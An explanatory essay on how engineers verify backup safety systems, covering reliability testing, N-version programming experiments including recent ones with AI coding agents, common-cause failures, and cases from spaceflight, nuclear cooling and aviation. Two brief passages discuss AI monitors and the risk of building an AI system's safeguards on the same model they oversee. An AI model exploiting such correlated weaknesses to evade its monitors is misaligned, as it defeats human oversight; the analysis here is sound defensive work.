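Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was present from the start, not because it wears out or gets stuck. Engineers can therefore test a software backup by giving it many simulated demands and counting the failures.

If a backup fails independently on each demand with probability p, the chance that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, this is just under 5%. So if the backup handles about 3,000 demands without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

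| Claim about the probability of failure on demand | Corresponding level | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 |
| Below 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 |
| Below 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| Below 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take three weeks on one computer and 30,000 take about seven months. Engineers can shorten this by running copies of the software in parallel. If one demand fails, the same claim of one in a thousand needs about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000. If the engineers then fix the fault, they are testing a new program, and the earlier successes can't simply carry over. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix could make the software less reliable by any amount.

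The harder condition is that test demands must resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini write that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that engineers did not know how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The tests therefore provide evidence about p in the earlier formula, but not about c or q.

Even representative tests provide little evidence about rare demands. If regional disasters make up 1% of demands, only about 30 of 3,000 representative tests will simulate one. Thirty successes support only the claim that the backup fails in fewer than about 10% of disasters. Engineers can run extra disaster tests, but then they have to weight the results by how often each kind of demand happens, which they often don't know. Developers who replay recorded incidents to an AI monitor have the same problem.

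Someone also has to decide whether the backup responded correctly to each simulated demand. This may be easy for a simple shutdown system, which either sent the shutdown signal in time or didn't, but a backup that flies an aircraft may require a detailed simulation of what happened next.

### Why very low probabilities are out of reach

Some systems need to be far more reliable than one failure in a thousand demands. Critical systems on airliners often have a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Littlewood and Strigini think this is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they doubt that anyone can show that complex software meets the target.

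In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

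Testers can fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but the remaining faults may take too long to find. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

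Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In tests of a command and control system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

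These arguments are strongest for software that runs continuously, such as flight controls that process ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that for a system that receives one input a month, testing to the 10⁻⁹ target would take only 16 days if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. They consider this estimate optimistic because slower systems usually do more work per input, and they leave systems with few inputs out of their main argument.

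Suppose a primary system fails once a decade, and 3,000 representative tests show that its backup fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If the tests cover every kind of demand, both systems fail together less than once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. No one could demonstrate that rate by running the whole system and waiting. Engineers can support it by combining the primary system's failure rate with the backup's test results, but only if the tests include the conditions that exist after the primary system has failed. For example, a fire that destroys the primary system might also damage the backup's cables, and 3,000 tests with intact cables would not reveal this.

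In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. His reason for trying is the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. An operator who only follows a standard, without estimating reliability where possible, may miss opportunities to reduce risk. Ashmore's argument is compatible with that of Butler and Finelli, who deny only that testing can establish extremely low failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

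### Escape from a rocket during launch

Even 30 realistic tests of a crew escape system would be extremely expensive. *Abort effectiveness* is rocket engineers' term for the share of launch failures that the crew would survive. It depends on when the rocket fails, because escaping from a stationary rocket is very different from escaping from one at supersonic speed.

Suppose an escape would succeed 95% of the time in 60% of launch failures, 80% of the time in another 30%, and never in the remaining 10%. The abort effectiveness is then 0.57 + 0.24, or 81%. If one launch in 100 fails, the crew dies in about one launch in 530. Even if every escape in the first two groups succeeded, the crew would still die in one launch in 1,000.

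Every Space Shuttle flight began with a phase in which no abort was survivable. For about two minutes, the two solid-fuel boosters could not be shut down, and the orbiter could not safely separate from them while they burned. *Challenger* broke up during this phase, 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Once the boosters had burned out, the Shuttle could lose one of its three main engines and still return to the launch site, land across the Atlantic or continue to a lower orbit. If two or three engines failed, there were still parts of the ascent with no survivable abort.

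After the accident, NASA added a pole that would help the crew bail out of an orbiter in a stable glide. This increased the number of failures with a verified escape, but it did not cover the first two minutes of flight. In 135 missions, the Shuttle made one abort during ascent, when an engine shut down in July 1985 and the crew continued to a lower orbit than planned. No crew ever tried the abort that would return the orbiter to the launch site.

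Later American capsules carry engines that can pull or push them away from a failing rocket. Their developers tested this in flight:

| Capsule | Escape from the launch pad | Escape during ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Orion (NASA) | May 2010 | July 2019, using a test capsule without parachutes |
| Crew Dragon (SpaceX) | May 2015 | January 2020, about a minute and a half after launch |
| Starliner (Boeing) | November 2019, when one of three main parachutes did not open | No flight test; Boeing relied on analysis and other tests |

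Two successes in two flights would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than 78% of the time. The flights are much more useful as checks on a model. Engineers predict the forces on the capsule and its path, compare them with the measurements, and then use the model for the parts of the ascent they haven't tested. They also choose difficult conditions for the flights. A capsule on the pad has little height for its parachutes to open, and one in the middle of the ascent has to escape against strong air resistance.

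A capsule that escapes at two difficult points will probably also escape between them, because forces such as air resistance mostly change smoothly with speed and height. This argument is weaker for the software that detects the failure and starts the escape. Littlewood and Strigini point out that small changes in the input to a digital system can produce completely different outputs, so success at two points doesn't imply success between them. The planned flights also mainly tested escape from rockets that were still under control, but in a real failure the rocket might explode or tumble.

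### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

If a large coolant pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the emergency core cooling system has to pump in water before the fuel melts, even if the reactor has already shut down. In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, came to depend heavily on this backup. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, the AEC had previously counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. But in 1967, an expert task force concluded that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment if emergency cooling failed.

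The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to test emergency cooling in a small experimental reactor in Idaho called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). But it diverted money to a different type of reactor, and LOFT fell years behind schedule. Meanwhile, utilities were ordering large power plants.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests with an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. Nobody had predicted this, which cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was using in place of a full-scale test. The result didn't show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and in the layout of its water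 channels.

The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it looked for a solution. In June 1971 it published interim rules to compensate for a backup that no one had tested properly. The rules in effect limited the heat a reactor could generate, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, considered the rules inadequate, and other critics called for the 11 plants then operating to shut down. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also doubted the rules. Public hearings began in early 1972, filled 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

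The final rule, which the AEC announced in December 1973, made what the NRC history calls "small but important revisions" to the interim rules. Plants could keep operating if their owners showed by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Owners had to use deliberately unfavourable assumptions, such as 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard estimate and the most damaging single failure in the cooling equipment. For a break in an inlet pipe of a pressurised-water reactor, they also had to assume that all the emergency water injected in the first phase of the accident was lost, which was harsher than the 90% loss in the small-scale tests.

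Such a calculation only has to err on the safe side, not predict the accident accurately, and this more modest claim is easier to defend when data are scarce. But engineers can be pessimistic only about effects they know of, and an assumption that is pessimistic for one accident may be irrelevant to another.

LOFT finally ran its first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The fuel tubes stayed below 1,000°F because water returned to the core and cooled them sooner than expected. In a more severe test in 1982, the operators made the coolant pumps stop circulating water early on, and the tubes reached about 1,500°F, still well below the limit. LOFT was much smaller than a power reactor, so engineers still needed models to scale up the results. But its experiments gave good evidence that the required calculations were conservative for large breaks. In 1988, the NRC began to accept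 more realistic calculations as long as the plant's owner accounted for their uncertainty.

The first serious loss of coolant at a US commercial plant happened at Three Mile Island in March 1979, three months after LOFT's first nuclear test. The coolant escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, not through a large broken pipe. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the instruments confused the operators, who did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant and reduced the system's flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. LOFT's researchers then turned to experiments on small leaks.

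## Do the primary system and the backup fail together?

At Three Mile Island, the operators' misunderstanding both prolonged the leak and weakened the backup. Testing the cooling pumps alone would not have revealed this risk. The p in the formula for the residual failure rate has to include such shared causes, so it can be much higher than the figure engineers get by testing the backup alone.

### When multiplying is valid

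Many plants have two protection systems, called channels, and either one can shut the process down. An overheating reactor is then a demand on both channels. The chance that both miss it is

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup fails, given that the primary has failed)

If the failures are independent, the probability that the backup fails when the primary has failed is the backup's ordinary probability of failure on demand. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would then both fail on one demand in a million.

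Now suppose that both channels measure pressure through the same pipe, and that dirt blocks the pipe on one demand in 100,000. The channels fail together on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, which is 11 times the product of their separate failure rates. The blockage causes about 91% of the joint failures but only 1% of each channel's failures, so an engineer who studied either channel's test record could easily overlook it. Making both channels ten times more reliable in every other respect would reduce the joint failure rate only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

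### The beta factor

For hardware, engineers often estimate shared failures with the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other component. It was 1% in the pipe example. Typical values for redundant equipment are about 1% to 10%. Engineers often choose a value using a checklist, where precautions such as separate cables and different designs lower β.

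If two of the emergency shutdown valves from the earlier example are in the same pipeline, either can stop the flow. With only a full test every five years, each valve has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.022. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00048, which underestimates the chance that both fail if the operator tests them on the same day. Both are then most likely to be out of order late in the five years, so averaging their joint probability over time gives 0.00064, even without shared causes. Shared causes add roughly β × 0.022, where β is the fraction of each valve's failures that come from shared causes.

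| β | Average chance that neither valve closes | Corresponding level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00064 | SIL 3 |
| 1% | 0.00085 | SIL 3 |
| 5% | 0.0017 | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 0.0027 | SIL 2 |

The pair drops out of the SIL 3 range once β rises to a little under 2%. If β is 5%, adding a third identical valve doesn't return the system to that range, because in this model the shared causes disable all three valves and contribute 0.0011 by themselves. Most plants see too few joint failures to measure β for their own equipment, so the choice between 1% and 5% is largely a matter of judgement.

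The model suits software less well. Two copies of a program contain the same faults and fail on the same input, as happened on the Ariane 501 rocket in 1996 and in Britain's air traffic control system in 2023. One remedy is to have different people write the second program.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Its supporters expected teams working separately to make unrelated mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this expectation.

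Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used different tests for each one so that they would not filter out the faults that programs had in common. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

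The programs were individually very reliable, but they often failed together. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, while independent failures would produce less than one such case in a million inputs.

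For a primary system with one backup, the figures for pairs are more useful. The table implies that two of the 27 programs picked at random would both fail on about 13 inputs in a million on average. One program alone would fail on about 700, so adding the second prevents about 98% of failures. But 13 is still 36 times the 0.36 joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. The p that matters for a backup is its failure rate on inputs where the primary has failed, which averages about 1.8% for these programs, compared with 0.07% on all inputs.

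Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but sometimes gave the wrong answer at the programs' limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for either mistake. The shared faults they examined also involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher or a leak between classmates does not explain them.

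### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment measured a casual classroom process, with a small problem, a six-page specification and too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs, testers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. They expected that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson saw.

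Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs compared well in quality with those from other experiments. Their average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.006 in an experiment led by NASA and 0.27 in an earlier one by a member of the UCLA group (though that one may have used harder inputs). The students who wrote the programs had also tested them before the 200 acceptance tests. UCLA's specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers less room to differ.

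Their most important point is that programs can fail together without having identical faults. Many of the faults that made their programs fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. UCLA had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. The NASA team ran that test on its own 20 programs, developed with a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

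The reply makes a convincing case against assuming that programs fail independently. It is weaker evidence about professional teams on large projects, because all of these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson mention one participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed together with that of a student who had none, but this is an anecdote. They objected to reliability calculations that assume independence, but never claimed that N-version programming was useless. Groups of three of their programs, with majority voting, failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs.

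### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those ran on a million inputs without failing. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Different agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

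Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the original average, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, the share was 24%. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model. This is a reason for concern when developers build an AI system's safeguards on the same model those safeguards are meant to control.

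Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Part of that increase is probably statistical, because the score Nogueira and colleagues used grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. But any real increase would be a problem for a backup, which may be needed most in unusual conditions.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

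Eckhardt and Lee had proposed an explanation in 1985. In their model, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise, some demands are harder than others for every designer. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team writes a program that fails on demand x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

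The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict, even if the teams never communicate. The two valves that the operator tests on the same day behave similarly, with the time since the last test in place of difficulty.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes

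P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose there are only two kinds of demand, a sudden rise in pressure and a slow leak, and they are equally common. Programs written with method A fail on sudden rises with probability 0.018 and on slow leaks with probability 0.002. For method B, these probabilities are reversed, so programs written with either method have an average failure probability of 0.01.

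| Channels | Both fail on a sudden rise | Both fail on a slow leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs from method A | 0.000324 | 0.000004 | 0.000164 |
| One from A and one from B | 0.000036 | 0.000036 | 0.000036 |
| Prediction from multiplying the averages | – | – | 0.0001 |

Two programs developed with the same method do 64% worse than they would if their failures were independent, while a pair developed with different methods does almost three times better than independence predicts. Diversity can therefore achieve more than independence, which is a reason to deliberately choose methods with different weaknesses and not just keep the teams apart.

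Engineers rarely know the covariance for a real system. They could run both channels on the same demands, but showing with 95% confidence that the pair fails less than once in a million demands takes about three million tests without a joint failure, as many as a single channel would need for the same claim. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates where it would be most valuable. Without any information about the covariance, engineers can say only that the pair fails no more often than its more reliable channel.

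### A backup that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by using the probability that the backup is "perfect", meaning that it has no fault that would ever make it miss a demand. The primary channel is complex, so engineers assume that it has faults and estimate how often it fails. The backup is simple enough that it may be perfect, as with the hard-wired system that backs up the protection software at Sizewell B. Let pA be the probability that the primary fails on a demand, and pB the probability that the backup is *not* perfect.

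The argument has three steps:

1. If the backup is perfect, the pair never fails.
2. If the backup is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the primary does.
3. Whether the backup is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that it is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the primary will fail on this particular demand.

It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

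If the primary fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here even if some demands are much harder than others.

The 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it fails on up to one demand in 1,000. If a manufacturer installs the same backup in 50 plants, whichever possibility is true applies to all 50.

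The 1% is the doubt that remains, after proofs and tests, about whether the backup has any relevant fault. It is also not a failure rate that engineers could establish with the 299 successful tests needed for SIL 2. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure of the backup during the final assessment would disprove the claim of perfection, and they say the developers must then replace the whole channel.

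The bound covers only design faults, so engineers have to account for random hardware failures separately. It also omits causes that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these:

P(both fail) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance also recommended for claims about common-cause failure. The total in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers could reduce both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴, the product would be 10⁻⁸, a thousand times smaller, but the total would fall by only about half.

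### Doubts that go together

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If the primary fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor has reason to worry that the backup's developers did too.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, pA is 0.0002 and pB is 0.002. If they understood them badly, pA is 0.0018 and pB is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of pA × pB over the two cases is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, because pA and pB are high in the same case. This is the same arithmetic as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, applied to the assessor's beliefs instead of the demands.

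Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to make C large enough to absorb this connection as well, which they concede may be too pessimistic for systems that need extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, developed an alternative that doesn't require independent beliefs. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts (5% and 10%) works however the doubts are related, but it doesn't limit the pair's failure probability in the other 15% of cases.

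Regulators may also hesitate to accept that anything is perfect. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore consider a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose failure probability is so small that it would probably never fail in the lifetime of a whole fleet. If a quasi-perfect backup fails on at most one demand in ten million, the bound in the example rises only slightly, from 10⁻⁵ to at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

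*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a more general way to handle partial beliefs. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and use the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits those beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a backup is perfect but has no idea how often it would fail if it isn't. The backup then handles 3,000 representative demands without a failure. The most pessimistic assumption is that, if the backup is imperfect, it fails on about one demand in 2,900. A much less reliable backup would probably have failed during the tests, and a much more reliable one would add little risk. On this assumption, the chance that the backup fails on the next demand is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

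The pair can't fail unless the backup does, so the same figure also limits the pair's probability of failure, and the assessor doesn't have to assume anything about the primary. But the figure depends on the assessor's initial 90% confidence. If the assessor had been only 50% sure, the limit would be 9.3 × 10⁻⁵. The initial confidence can't come from the tests, so the assessor needs other evidence for it, such as a proof.

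### What diversity can and cannot secure

Engineers can make the two channels different in several ways, and each removes some shared causes and leaves others.

| What differs | Shared causes it can remove | Shared causes that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A fault in one program or circuit | An error in the common specification, or demands that are hard for everyone |
| Supplier | A bad production batch, or one company's habits | A common subcontractor, or the same misreading of the requirements |
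| Signal, such as temperature instead of pressure | A faulty type of sensor, or an event that one measurement shows poorly | A shared cable, or an event that neither measurement shows |
| Energy source | The loss of one power or fuel supply | A flood, fire or earthquake that reaches both |

A connection between the channels can also undo the diversity. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One of the two fuel computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless it registered both fuel computers as failed, which it did not. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby, who describe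 the case, suggest that a monitor should instead have checked how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

Diversity can also increase false alarms, since a second channel that can act on its own can also act when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to regain control.

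## What service records and accident reports show

The designers of Flight 903's monitor assumed that a very fast roll had to be a data error. Proofs and tests rarely reveal a wrong assumption like this, because engineers base them on the same assumption, though a real emergency can. Service records suggest how often a backup works in practice, and accident reports explain individual failures, but both leave out a lot.

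### A parachute for the whole aircraft

The Cirrus SR20, a small four-seat aircraft, carries a parachute that can lower the entire aircraft to the ground. When the pilot pulls a handle, a rocket pulls the parachute out. According to Cirrus' *CAPS Guide* (2021), test pilots deployed it from stalls, from a spin and at speeds of up to 133 knots. The aircraft lost less than 400 feet when the pilot deployed the parachute in level flight. The Cirrus Design handbook gives a loss of 920 feet after a one-turn spin. The parachute is therefore verified only up to 133 knots and above a minimum height, which depends on how the aircraft is flying.

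A spin can start when one wing stalls (loses lift) before the other. American rules required small single-engine aircraft either to resist spinning or to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. Cirrus asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept the parachute instead. The FAA can do this by finding an *equivalent level of safety*, which means that the manufacturer meets a rule's purpose in a different way. The finding for the SR20 appears in *Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), a paper from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which coordinated European aviation regulators.

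The FAA reviewed 1,771 stall and spin accidents. In 93% of them, the pilot lost control below the height at which aircraft circle an airport, and the FAA considered this too low for recovery. It then excluded accidents that involved bad weather or aircraft that had passed more extensive spin tests. Among the rest, ordinary spin recovery might have helped only nine aircraft. The FAA also compared the two kinds of protection in eleven typical situations.

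| Expected result | Aircraft that meets the spin rule | Aircraft with the parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | 2 | 4 |
| May recover | 1 | 4 |
| Does not recover | 8 | 3 |

These are the FAA's judgements, not test results. For the parachute, "recovers" means only that the people on board survive. It would not save them in three situations, all of them stalls just after take-off or just before landing.

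The FAA didn't want pilots to use the parachute as a routine way to recover from spins, so it attached conditions. The parachute had to stop the fall within the height similar aircraft need to recover from a one-turn spin, even if the pilot waited one turn or three seconds before pulling the handle. The aircraft also had to be more controllable in a stall than the ordinary rules required. With the stick fully back, for example, the pilot had to be able to roll from 15 degrees of bank on one side to 15 degrees on the other without exceptional skill. The manual had to require pilots to deploy the parachute whenever they lost control.

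The European authorities wanted more information about spins. Cirrus's test pilots entered more than 60 and recovered from all of them within one turn, but the aircraft lost 1,200 to 1,800 feet each time. Recovery also required pushing the stick fully forward while the nose was already pointing steeply down, which few pilots would do by instinct. Cirrus therefore proposed deleting the recovery instructions from the manual, because a pilot who tried them before deploying the parachute might run out of height. It accepted that pilots would destroy some aircraft that they could have flown home. It also conceded that the 60 spins didn't cover every configuration and that the SR20 probably had some unrecoverable spins.

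The FAA let Cirrus skip in-flight tests of the parachute on its SF50 jet because the parachute received no certification credit, meaning it didn't replace any other certification requirement, according to *Flying* magazine's "FAA Says Cirrus Won't Have to Test Jet Parachute in Flight."

### How many people the parachute saved

By 2021, the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association had counted more than 100 deployments in which the parachute opened properly. More than 200 people survived and one died. The association knew of no deaths in deployments within the demonstrated speed and height limits.

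Outside those limits, the parachute may not have time to open. In February 2009, an SR20 began to spin near Deltona, Florida, during a training flight. Witnesses told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that the parachute came out just before the aircraft disappeared below the trees. The parachute did not inflate, and both pilots died. The equipment can also fail by itself. In May 2013, according to another NTSB report, a pilot lost control of an SR22, a more powerful version of the SR20, near Dallas. He pulled the handle and the rocket fired, but the parachute stayed in its compartment. The pilot was unhurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

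Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson (2017) tried to measure the parachute's effect using 268 Cirrus accidents from 2001 to 2016. Eight of the 57 accidents with a deployment were fatal (14%), compared with 82 of the 211 without one (39%). The odds of a fatal accident were about four times as high without a deployment. Adjusting for other differences between the accidents raised that ratio to 13.

That is strong evidence that the parachute helps, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment, as the jump from four to 13 shows. Many accidents without a deployment are minor runway mishaps, which makes the parachute look less useful than it is. But pilots who had time to pull the handle may have been in less danger than those who didn't.

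### A pull-up system that does nothing when in doubt

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rescued the unconscious F-16 student pilot in 2016. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over if a crash is imminent.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and avoiding collisions with the ground third. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it can't determine that the danger is real or that acting would make things safer. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

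This order makes sense because fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose. If the system kept pulling up when nothing was wrong, it could distract or disorient them, and they would switch it off. Suppose a sensitive version would prevent 99% of crashes into the ground, but half of all pilots switch it off, so it prevents only about 50%. A version that intervenes less readily and prevents 90% is much better if every pilot leaves it on, even though it performs worse on a test range.

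Auto GCAS is meant for controllable aircraft about to hit the ground, for example when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. It does not cover engine failures or mid-air collisions, for which engineers developed a separate system. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) from DVIDS, the US military's media service, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. How much of the harm Auto GCAS covers therefore depends on whether engineers count aircraft or deaths. Even a perfect system would leave about three quarters of the aircraft losses, but only a quarter of the F-16 pilot deaths.

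The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in 2014. Jackman (2016) reported in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* that the 2016 rescue was the system's fourth confirmed save. By about the end of 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted ten aircraft and 11 pilots saved. The FAA project's introduction also credits the F-16 system with preventing every crash of this kind since it was introduced.

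### What a count of saves leaves out

Ten saves without a failure would be weak evidence for a low p, even if every save were a fair test. They would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails on fewer than 26% of demands, by the same calculation used for failure-free software tests. The Air Force has better reasons to trust Auto GCAS, including its flight tests.

Counting a parachute deployment as a save also requires judging what would have happened without it. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when a Cirrus pilot deployed the parachute after an engine failure and might have landed in a field. Some people who survived a deployment would have survived without it.

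Often nobody knows how many times a backup was needed. The FAA admitted in the SR20 finding that it did not know how many pilots lose control each year. It guessed that few do so at altitude, because otherwise it would have heard about them. But its review covered only accidents, so it left out any pilot who entered a spin at 5,000 feet, recovered and flew home. The FAA noted that accidents at altitude might be rare because the rule required aircraft to recover from spins. If so, the nine accidents are little help in estimating how many people the old rule protected. This weakens the argument that spin recovery hardly mattered, though it doesn't make the decision wrong, since the parachute also works at altitude.

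Backup failures are often missing from these records. Investigators study nearly every fatal crash, but an operator who finds a flat battery during maintenance may replace it without reporting it. Unnecessary activations are also easy to miss unless they cause damage.

People also change their behaviour once they have a backup. Suppose that without parachutes, a group of pilots would lose control ten times a year, killing everyone on board each time. With parachutes, they fly in worse weather and lose control 40 times a year. The parachute saves them in 30 of those cases, but there are still ten fatal accidents a year. These numbers are invented, and the Cirrus data don't show such an effect. But a count of saves couldn't rule it out, because in this example f in the residual-failure formula rises while p falls.

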